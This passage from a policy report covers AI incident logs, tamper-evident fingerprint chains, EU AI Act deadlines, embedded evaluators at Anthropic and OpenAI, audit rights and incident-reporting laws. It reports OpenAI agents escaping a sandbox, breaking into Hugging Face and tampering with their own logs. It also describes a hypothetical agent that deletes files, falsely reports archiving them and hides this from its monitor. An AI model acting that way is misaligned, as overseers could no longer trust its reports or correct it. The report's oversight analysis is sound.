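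### How to tell whether somebody changed the log

An organisation under investigation may be tempted to edit its log. Software can make such edits detectable with fingerprints, short strings of characters calculated from a text. Changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good method nobody can feasibly write another text with the same fingerprint.

In the open-source program that Ojewale and colleagues built, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here is a three-entry example with invented fingerprints, shortened to four characters:

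| Entry | Text | Fingerprint of the entry before | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads permit: expires 4 March 2027 | (none) | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent asks to freeze the account | 7c1e | b05a |
| 3 | Clerk approves the freeze | b05a | 29df |

Suppose a forger changes "4 March" in entry 1 to "3 April" to hide the agent's mistake. The fingerprint of entry 1 becomes, say, e83b, but entry 2 still contains the old one, 7c1e. If the forger also corrects entry 2, its fingerprint no longer matches the b05a in entry 3. To hide the change, the forger has to rewrite every later entry.

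A forger who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain so that every fingerprint matches. To guard against this, the bank has to send the latest fingerprint, 29df, to somebody outside its control. Ojewale and colleagues suggest an external timestamping service, among other options. The outside copy also reveals deletions from the end of the log. If somebody deleted entry 3, the two remaining entries would still match each other, but the outsider's fingerprint would no longer appear in the log.

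None of this proves that the entries were complete or true when the software wrote them. If the bank's software never saved the scan, the chain will still be intact. If an agent writes its own log and falsely records a clerk's approval, the chain will preserve the false entry. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a successful check shows only that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log".

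OpenAI's agents have tampered with their own logs, so software that the agent cannot access should write the log. Investigators can then compare the log with an independent record, such as the time the bank's account system registered the freeze.

### What a full log exposes

The two papers differ on how much text to keep. Ezell and colleagues want companies to store complete inputs and outputs by default, at least for an initial period. Ojewale and colleagues prefer metadata, such as times and version numbers, to raw text, and their program can store a fingerprint of a request instead of its words. If the customer later produces the agent's letter, the bank can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is genuine. But nobody can search fingerprints for misread dates, so a log without any text is nearly useless for finding a fault nobody has noticed yet.

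Logged text can also harm people if it leaks. Removing names gives only partial protection. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with each name replaced by a number. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one user, a woman in Georgia, partly from her searches for local services and for people with her surname. Chatbot conversations often contain far more personal detail than searches.

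An agent's log can include passwords and access keys that a user gave it, so anyone who steals the log may get into the user's accounts. Software should remove these before storing the log, since an investigator rarely needs the password itself.

A court may also force a company to keep logs longer than it planned. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and argued that the conversations might contain evidence. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

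OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. In January 2026 a district judge upheld a further order to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The people in those chats had no part in the lawsuit. A law that requires companies to keep more logs for safety would also give courts more records to demand for other purposes.

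There are several ways to reduce these risks, and each makes some investigations harder:

- **Short retention** limits how much a thief or a court can obtain. But if the bank had deleted the agent's records after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone by January, two months before the freeze. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that a company extends when an investigation begins, with longer periods for riskier work, such as helping people make financial decisions.
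- **Sampling** works well for common faults on large services. A developer that keeps a random 1% of ten million daily exchanges would still have about one of the 100 wrong dates each day, or 30 a month. For any particular customer who complains, however, there is a 99% chance that the relevant exchange is missing.
- **Redaction** removes personal details before storage or sharing, but it can remove the evidence too. Software that treats an expiry date as personal information would delete the one detail that mattered here. It is therefore safer to redact the copy that goes into an incident report and keep the original under tighter control.
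- **Restricted access** to the full text, such as Anthropic's limit to a few approved reviewers, deters curious employees but offers much less protection against a court order.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that an organisation often can't know in advance which data it will need to judge how serious an incident was, which is a reason to keep the full text at least briefly. A reasonable compromise would be to keep it for a month or two, or longer where an agent can move money or freeze accounts, and to keep a much smaller record of versions, permissions and approvals for years.

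Cost is a weaker objection to logging text exchanges than to logging agents that use a browser. At 20 kilobytes each, ten million text exchanges a day would take up about six terabytes a month, which fits on one large hard drive. If ten million agent sessions a day each produced 50 megabytes of browser images, they would take up 500 terabytes a day.

### What EU law will require, and when

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on AI logs, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. The provider is often a different company from the one that trained the model. If a bank builds its own hiring tool on Claude, the bank is the provider of that tool.

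| Article | Who has to act | What they must do | Did the 2026 amendment move the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life | Yes |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months | Yes |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, warn the provider and the authorities of risks, and keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months | Yes |
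| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life | No |

The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for the listed uses.

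Article 72 is in a different chapter of the Act, and the amendment did not change its date, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the amendment did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect yet. The European Commission's guidance on how to plan this monitoring is not due until 2 September 2027.

Many systems may be exempt for longer, because the logging duties apply to a high-risk system launched before the new date only if the company later makes significant changes to the design. A credit-scoring tool launched in November 2027 might never have to meet these duties. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

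The Act is also vague about what a log must contain. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It gives a minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, tool calls or permissions, so a provider might be able to comply with a log that has too little detail to explain an incident like the frozen account.

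A six-month minimum would have been long enough in the bank's case, since only about three months passed between the misreading and the freeze. But if the agent had read the permit in August 2026, the log could have been gone by March. Both retention duties also cover only logs under the company's own control, so if a cloud company holds them, the provider and the deployer may each say the duty is not theirs.

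Even a provider with good logs may not be able to explain them. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on how to apply the Act to a hiring system built on another company's model. They found that the system's builder, which is responsible for complying, may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer.

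The Act's logging duties would probably not help with any of the three wrong dates at the start of this report. A general chatbot that answers a traveller's question is not normally high-risk, checking a permit's expiry date at a bank is probably not high-risk either, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Who should keep the logs

The best custodian depends on who already has the data, who can interpret it and who might want to hide it.

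| Custodian | Consumer service | Bank | Classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best for full logs, because it already has the chats and can search them for patterns | Poor for full logs, because of the bank's duties of confidentiality | Ruled out by secrecy, unless cleared staff work inside the network |
| Deployer | Usually the same company as the developer | Best for full logs, if the bank has staff to review them | Best for full logs |
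| Independent third party | Good for fingerprints, risky for chats | Good for fingerprints and reports of faults | Possible only with security clearance |
| Regulator | Risky, because a government would hold millions of private chats | Reasonable for the records of a particular incident | An inspector inside government could keep a copy |
| Sealed storage | Useful after a serious incident | Useful if the bank loses or deletes its own log | Useful if the keys stay inside government |

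For a consumer service, moving the full logs away from the developer would create another copy of very private conversations without making faults much easier to find. If the developer keeps the logs, the main danger is that it could quietly delete or edit evidence of its own mistakes. An outside body that holds only the daily fingerprints could detect this without being able to read the chats.

A regulator can stop a company from deleting logs without storing them itself. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment to the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can order companies to keep data that it needs to check whether they are complying with the Act. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. It would not normally cover an assistant that a bank built on another company's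 model. Information that the AI Office collects this way may be used only to enforce the Act. That is a useful safeguard, but it may not stop a court from demanding the company's own copy.

The bank should keep its own full log. It already holds the scan and the customer's file, and its staff may lawfully read them. The developer doesn't need most of this. When the bank suspects the model is at fault, it can send the developer the version, the settings and an invented permit that produces the same mistake. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using signed pointers to connect records held by different companies. The bank would publish a reference to an entry in its log with a few harmless details, such as the model version. An auditor could later check that the entry exists and that nobody has changed it, while the customer's data stays at the bank. A neutral organisation could collect such pointers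 from many banks and notice that several had reported the same fault.

Sealed storage offers more privacy but is much less useful for finding faults. The bank could encrypt a copy of its log and divide the key between itself and an outside body, so that neither could open it alone. After a serious incident, they would open only the relevant part. But nobody would look at the log until someone had noticed a problem, so they would find out why the account was frozen but miss the hundreds of other misread permits. A court could also order both keyholders to open the log.

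On a classified network, the full logs should stay inside, where the agency can combine them and have cleared staff search for faults. The agency could release a short summary of the model's fault. For the misread date, the summary would give the model version, an invented permit in place of the real document, the wrong answer and the correct one. It would leave out the unit and the time of the error. Even the number of errors could reveal how busy the network was, so the agency might give only a rough frequency and release its summaries in monthly batches. A security officer would have to approve each batch, which takes time and may remove some useful details.

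The agency could include a coded reference to the original log entry, so that a cleared inspector could later check the summary's accuracy. The developer would never see the logistics officer's question, but it could reproduce the fault, correct the next version of the model and warn the bank.

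## Who could be given the right to inspect?

A log is no use to outsiders unless somebody lets them read it. An audit right is a power, from contract or law, to inspect records, systems or staff and to report the findings. How much it is worth depends on five terms:

1. who inspects;
2. what they may see;
3. when they may come;
4. what they may publish;
5. what follows a bad finding.

A single bad term can undermine an otherwise broad right to inspect. Suppose an inspector may read every log at a bank but has to give two months' notice. If the bank deletes its logs after 30 days, every log it held when the notice arrived will be gone before the visit.

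*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only question the system and read its answers. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal activity. Outside-the-box access adds code, documents, data and the company's own test results. An auditor with black-box access could reproduce the misread date if they thought to try a European permit. Outside-the-box access might also show that the developer had never tested one.

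### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), gives the terms in detail. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements.

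| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff | Transluce staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees, except customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, the models' internal design | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts from training and testing |
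| When they may come | Continuing access | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| What they may publish | Their analysis, without Anthropic's consent, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information if OpenAI requests them | A report on released models only, with similar redactions |
| What follows a bad finding | METR can publish it, but has no announced power to order a change | Apollo can publish it, but has no announced power to order a change | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report |

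METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Neither company has let these evaluators examine how customers use its models. Anthropic excludes all customer data. METR may report on incidents and on how well Anthropic's safeguards work, so it could presumably ask how the company looks for wrong answers, but it couldn't read the conversation in which the traveller got one. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", according to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes. Transluce will publish results about models that customers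 use, but it will get them from OpenAI's tests.

There are good reasons for inspection to start inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone would also miss the many risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

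A separate Anthropic pilot came closer to ordinary use. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without receiving the raw transcripts. The conversations came from consumer plans, which excluded business and API customers like the bank. The samples were also small for finding rare faults. If each conversation contained one exchange, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 exchanges would appear about two or three times in a group's sample. The researchers could not have opened the original conversations to check the date.

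### What readers get to see

METR, an outside reviewer, has already used Anthropic's private records to assess its monitoring. On 20 October it published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, done under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. As 春夏冬 recounts, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because the safeguards were good. It also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. The unredacted version included past cases of worrying behaviour and how the monitors had responded, and after reading these METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public information suggested.

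Anthropic made no redactions to that review, but a fortnight later it made many to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything in the assessment that was not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

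*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of why the evidence matters. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, the company was less certain and considered it plausible that the speed had more than doubled.

The October terms are narrower, because Anthropic can redact only material in categories it agreed to in advance, though it still decides what falls into those categories. METR may say publicly what access it had, so a reader can learn that something important is missing, but not what it is.

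OpenAI's assessors have similar rights, with some extra limits. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce also says that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access, and concludes that these agreements fall short of that pledge.

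### What officials can inspect by law

A company can usually decline to invite an evaluator back, but an official with a legal power to inspect does not need an invitation.

| Power | Who inspects | What they may see | When they may come | What they may publish | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, for general-purpose models | Its staff, or independent experts it appoints | Documents, then the model itself, if necessary including source code | When documents don't settle whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk | Findings, subject to rules protecting trade secrets | Orders to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model, and fines |
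| EU market-surveillance authorities, for high-risk systems | National officials | Documents and training and test data; source code only as a last resort | Once the postponed high-risk rules apply | Findings, subject to the same protection | Orders to correct, withdraw or recall the system |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Outside evaluators whom the developer engages | The model, its documentation and, where appropriate, its internal activity | Usually before release | The developer passes their reports to the AI Office | The developer has to take them into account when it assesses risk |

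The AI Office has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its powers are much stronger than METR's at Anthropic, but they are mainly for checking compliance and investigating large-scale risks. A misread date is unlikely to count as a large-scale risk, and evaluating a model doesn't by itself give the AI Office the bank's records of what happened afterwards.

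The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) cites EU guidelines under which these companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The code recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before release. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find qualified evaluators.

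National market-surveillance authorities could look more closely at a particular product, such as a bank's credit-scoring tool. They will have little to inspect until the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027.

In the United States, most state legislators have backed away from compulsory audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the bills up to June 2026. New York's legislators removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California's legislators added one to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, so the final law only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside auditor. Illinois S.B. 315, which CSIS lists as recently approved, does require third-party evaluation.

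California's law may still make some voluntary audits binding. Kodama and Chen explain that a large developer must follow its own published safety framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises an outside evaluation, the developer must carry it out or change the framework first, so companies have a reason to promise less.

### Rights that customers can negotiate

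A customer can also write an inspection right into its contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for US federal agencies, published a draft clause for AI contracts that would let the government run its own tests on the systems it buys. During the contract, an agency could test how a system answers its questions, decide what to release, and stop using the system if it fails. An agency that tested European permits every month would have a good chance of finding the date fault without the developer's records.

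Banks in the EU already have stronger rights under a 2022 regulation on the resilience of their computer systems. If a bank relies on a technology supplier for a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, anyone it appoints and its regulator the right to inspect the supplier. The results normally stay between these parties, and the bank can demand corrections or leave the supplier. An assistant that reads permits might not count as critical, but one that can freeze accounts is more likely to.

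In practice, many suppliers answer audit requests with a certificate or an accounting firm's report on their security. These documents show whether the supplier protects the bank's data, which is what most customers have wanted to know, but they provide little evidence of whether the model reads dates correctly.

Such contracts also mostly let the customer inspect the supplier, but in the case of the misread date, the bank has the evidence the developer needs. If the developer keeps no prompts, the bank's auditors would find no record of the mistake at the developer's offices. A more useful clause would let the developer ask for a bank's records of a suspected fault, with customers' details removed, and require the developer to tell its other customers what it found. After surveying 128 practitioners, Owotogbe and colleagues added one requirement to their list for auditors in response, on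 outside components and suppliers.

### Proposals for deeper audits

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed "frontier AI auditing". Auditors would check developers' safety and security claims against private information and judge their practices against agreed standards. They argued that publishing more information would not be enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of it secret and much of the rest takes expertise to interpret.

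The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The levels would help readers of an audit avoid mistaking a six-week visit for a thorough investigation.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo is using this method at OpenAI, where one of the claims is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. An evaluator can search the logs for a counterexample to that claim, which is much harder to do for a vague claim such as "our models are safe".

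The same method would suit deployed models. A developer could claim that it detects, within a week, any fault affecting more than one answer in 10,000. An auditor could secretly introduce a harmless fault of that size into a test version of the service and time how long the developer's staff take to notice. No known current agreement includes such a test, though the October review recommended that Anthropic test its monitoring from end to end by trying to get past it.

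### People who look without an invitation

Many faults become known because outsiders look for them. These outsiders may need to break a developer's terms of use, since tests of a model's safeguards can look exactly like misuse. The developer can close their accounts or, in the worst case, sue.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed two protections for independent researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would also protect researchers from losing their accounts. The group argued that fear of reprisals was discouraging useful research. They also argued that programmes where a company picks the researchers can't replace independent work, because the company may favour people unlikely to criticise it.

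A follow-up proposal in 2025 added a standard form for reporting flaws and a body to pass the reports on to every developer affected, because the same flaw often appears in several companies' models. Someone who found that a model misreads European dates could then warn the makers of other models, whose customers might be getting the same wrong answers.

US law gives researchers partial protection at best. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to use the main federal anti-hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and studying whether an AI system gives wrong dates or flatters users may not count as security research.

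By the five terms, this right is wide but gives shallow access. Anyone may inspect at any time and publish the results after a reasonable delay for repairs, but they see only what an ordinary user sees and can't order a correction. That access is often enough to find a fault. If the model misreads one European permit in 100, a researcher who submits 300 invented ones has about a 95% chance of catching the error at least once. Safe harbours still need limits, because a person planning a real attack can also claim to be testing.

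### Inspecting classified use

None of these outsiders has automatic access to a classified network, so the inspector there must have a security clearance. There are three plausible candidates.

| Term | Inspector general | Cleared outside evaluators | Resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The department's internal watchdog | A small team from another agency or a nonprofit | Permanent staff who answer to an office outside the units using the model |
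| What they may see | Almost any department record | The model and a sample of logs, inside the network | Logs, systems and staff at work |
| When they may come | For occasional audits | On a schedule, or after a serious failure | Any day, without notice |
| What they may publish | A public version, where secrecy allows | A summary after a security review | Regular summaries after a security review |
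| What follows a bad finding | Recommendations | Recommendations, unless Congress adds more | A report to senior officials, or a power to pause the system if Congress grants one |

The inspector general already has most of the legal power needed, but an audit every few years is too slow when the department wants new models in use within a month of their release.

Evaluators with security clearances could bring more technical skill. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is an obvious choice because it has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CSIS. It could repeat those tests inside the network on the exact version the military uses, using documents like the logistics officer's. A nonprofit might be more independent of the government, but its staff would need clearances, and they could publish much less than METR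 can at Anthropic.

Resident inspectors would see the most. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They have free access to the site, watch ordinary work as well as tests, and publish most of their findings. Bank regulators also keep examiners at the largest banks, and Dario Amodei cited them as a precedent when he promised to bring evaluators into Anthropic. Anthropic can tell its evaluators to leave, which a bank can't do with its examiners. Bank examiners can also demand changes, but they generally have to keep their findings secret, so METR, as an outside evaluator, has more freedom to disclose what it finds.

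A resident inspector on a military network would seldom find a rare fault by reading random answers, and would do far better to search the logs for known problems. If the bank reported the misread date and the developer passed on a warning, the inspector could search the logs for European documents, find out which units had relied on wrong dates, and tell them.

Secrecy is the most serious objection to giving inspectors access. Every extra person with access can leak or be recruited by a foreign service, and an inspector who sees the logs of many units would be an especially valuable target. These risks are a reason to keep the team small, record each search it makes and hold the logs inside the network, but they are a weaker reason to have no inspector, because the department already trusts contractors' staff to run the systems. Commanders may also fear that inspectors would interfere in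 operations, but Congress could let inspectors read and report without letting them stop anything.

### Whether inspectors stay independent

Inspectors who work beside the same people for years can come to share their assumptions. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules that apply to accountants, it has too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

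The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, and more access wouldn't resolve it. METR can still be useful. It criticised Anthropic's safeguards in its October review, while Anthropic still held a veto. But one candid review, at a time when both sides thought the risk was low, is weak evidence of what would happen if METR wanted to publish something that could stop a major Anthropic product launch.

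The nuclear commission moves resident inspectors to another plant after a few years to limit familiarity, but inspectors can still miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel almost to its thin inner lining. The plant had resident inspectors during the years the damage spread. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors noticed trouble but did not force the bank to act in time. It had 31 unresolved warnings from the Federal Reserve when it collapsed in 2023.

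Money can also threaten an auditor's independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, and 春夏冬 reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. An auditor with that much at stake has a reason not to upset its client. Enron's accountants had a similar problem before the energy company collapsed in 2001, after which Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

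Anthropic agrees that in the long run funding should come from the government or a fund with several contributors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators. Nuclear plants offer a workable model. Their owners pay fees to the commission, which chooses the inspectors, so an owner who dislikes a report can't hire a more lenient inspector.

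Skilled people may be harder to find than money. METR now has teams or projects at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and says it also gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. If the same few experts advise everyone, a problem they overlook at one company may go unnoticed at the others. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods already make their results hard to compare. Solaiman also noted that testing a complete agent, including the software around the model, is still expensive.

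AI can do some of the reading, as it did when Anthropic searched millions of its own transcripts for break-ins. An outside inspector would be wise to use a different company's model, since the one under inspection might overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

A small inspection programme for the department's most highly classified networks would cost little by military standards. Two resident inspectors for each of the eight suppliers on those networks would make 16 people. Even at $400,000 a year each for pay, vetting and secure offices, they would cost $6.4 million a year. Recruiting them would probably be harder than funding them, because they would need to understand these models, pass the vetting and be willing to turn down jobs at the companies that make them.

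## What must be reported, and to whom?

Inspectors can reach only a few companies, so governments also require companies to report some of their own failures. The table compares four sets of reporting rules. Of these, only California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have much practical effect as of December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Article 73 of the EU AI Act | EU code for general-purpose models |
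|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 for most purposes | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of the largest models | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers that signed the code |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same as in California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
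| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The same, with 5 days for cybersecurity breaches |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), or a suitable authority such as the police if the danger is imminent | The state, which is creating an oversight office | National market-surveillance authorities | The EU's AI Office |
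| Publicity | Confidential reports and an anonymous yearly summary | Yearly reports from the oversight office | No general duty to publish | No general duty to publish |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Each member state sets its own | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced New York's fines and oversight office. Illinois has since enacted a reporting law too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI.

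Article 73 seems to be in the same position as the monitoring duty in Article 72, which is in the same chapter of the AI Act. It has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems do not yet apply. Companies that have not signed the code, such as Meta, still have a legal duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The three states use one definition of a critical safety incident. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

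1. Someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain types, such as a cyberattack without human supervision.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
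4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to produce this behaviour don't count.

California's fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so even the maximum is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report, but the fine doesn't apply to them.

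### One case under four sets of rules

Suppose a home-care company uses an agent, built on a frontier model, to tidy its clients' files. The agent deletes 400 files, some with notes about medicines, and then reports that it has archived them. Staff discover the loss the next morning and restore the files from a backup, and nobody is hurt.

This probably doesn't have to be reported under any of the four. The care company didn't develop the model, so California and New York don't require it to report. The model's developer has to report only critical safety incidents, and this wasn't one, because nobody was injured and the agent misled its user rather than its developer. In the EU, a tool for tidying files is unlikely to count as high-risk. The code covers serious harm to property, but a loss repaired overnight from a backup is unlikely to qualify.

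If an AI system accidentally deletes client records at a care company in the EU, the company might have to tell its data-protection authority within 72 hours of finding out, because the General Data Protection Regulation treats accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. But the regulation is meant to protect the clients' data, so it doesn't require anyone to warn the model's developer or the other companies that use the same model.

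The answers change if we alter one fact at a time:

| What changes | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client dies | Perhaps | Perhaps | Only if the agent is part of a high-risk system | Yes, within 10 days |
| The agent also deceives the developer | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same as in California | No | Probably not |
| The agent works on a classified military network | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | No | Very unlikely |

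Suppose a carer who can't see the missing notes gives a client a medicine she is allergic to, and the client dies. Under SB 53, the developer has to report the death if it resulted from "loss of control" of the model, a term the law doesn't define. If the company had told the agent to delete nothing, the state could argue that the agent was out of control. The developer could reply that the agent had made an ordinary mistake. The code is much clearer, since it requires developers to report a death that the model helped to cause. But the developer first has to hear about the death, probably from the care company. Kodama and Chen explain that the code requires developers to tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report incidents, which should help.

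In another version of the case, nobody dies, but the agent hides its deletion of the 400 files by altering the records that the developer's monitoring system reads. California's law covers this kind of deception, but the developer has to report it only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer could argue that deleting 400 files is far from catastrophic, while a critic could respond that a model able to hide from its monitor would be much harder to stop if it did something worse. The EU rules depend mainly on harm, so the deception makes little difference under them.

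If an AI system misbehaved on a classified network, its developer would probably never find out. If it did, SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. But one kind of incident that SB 53 covers, a death or injury from loss of control, doesn't depend on that definition, so a developer that learned of such a death might have to tell California unless its contract forbade this. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Reporting inside the US government would depend on the defence bills that Congress is still considering.

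### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the definition and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, which left only the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer. That has three parts:

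- **Deception.** In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had tampered with their own logs, so this part now looks easier to establish.
- **Not a test designed to produce the behaviour.** OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack inside a closed environment. It had not designed the test to make them deceive the company or attack a real business, so the exemption for tests probably doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.
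- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest part to show, because a break-in with limited damage is a long way from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

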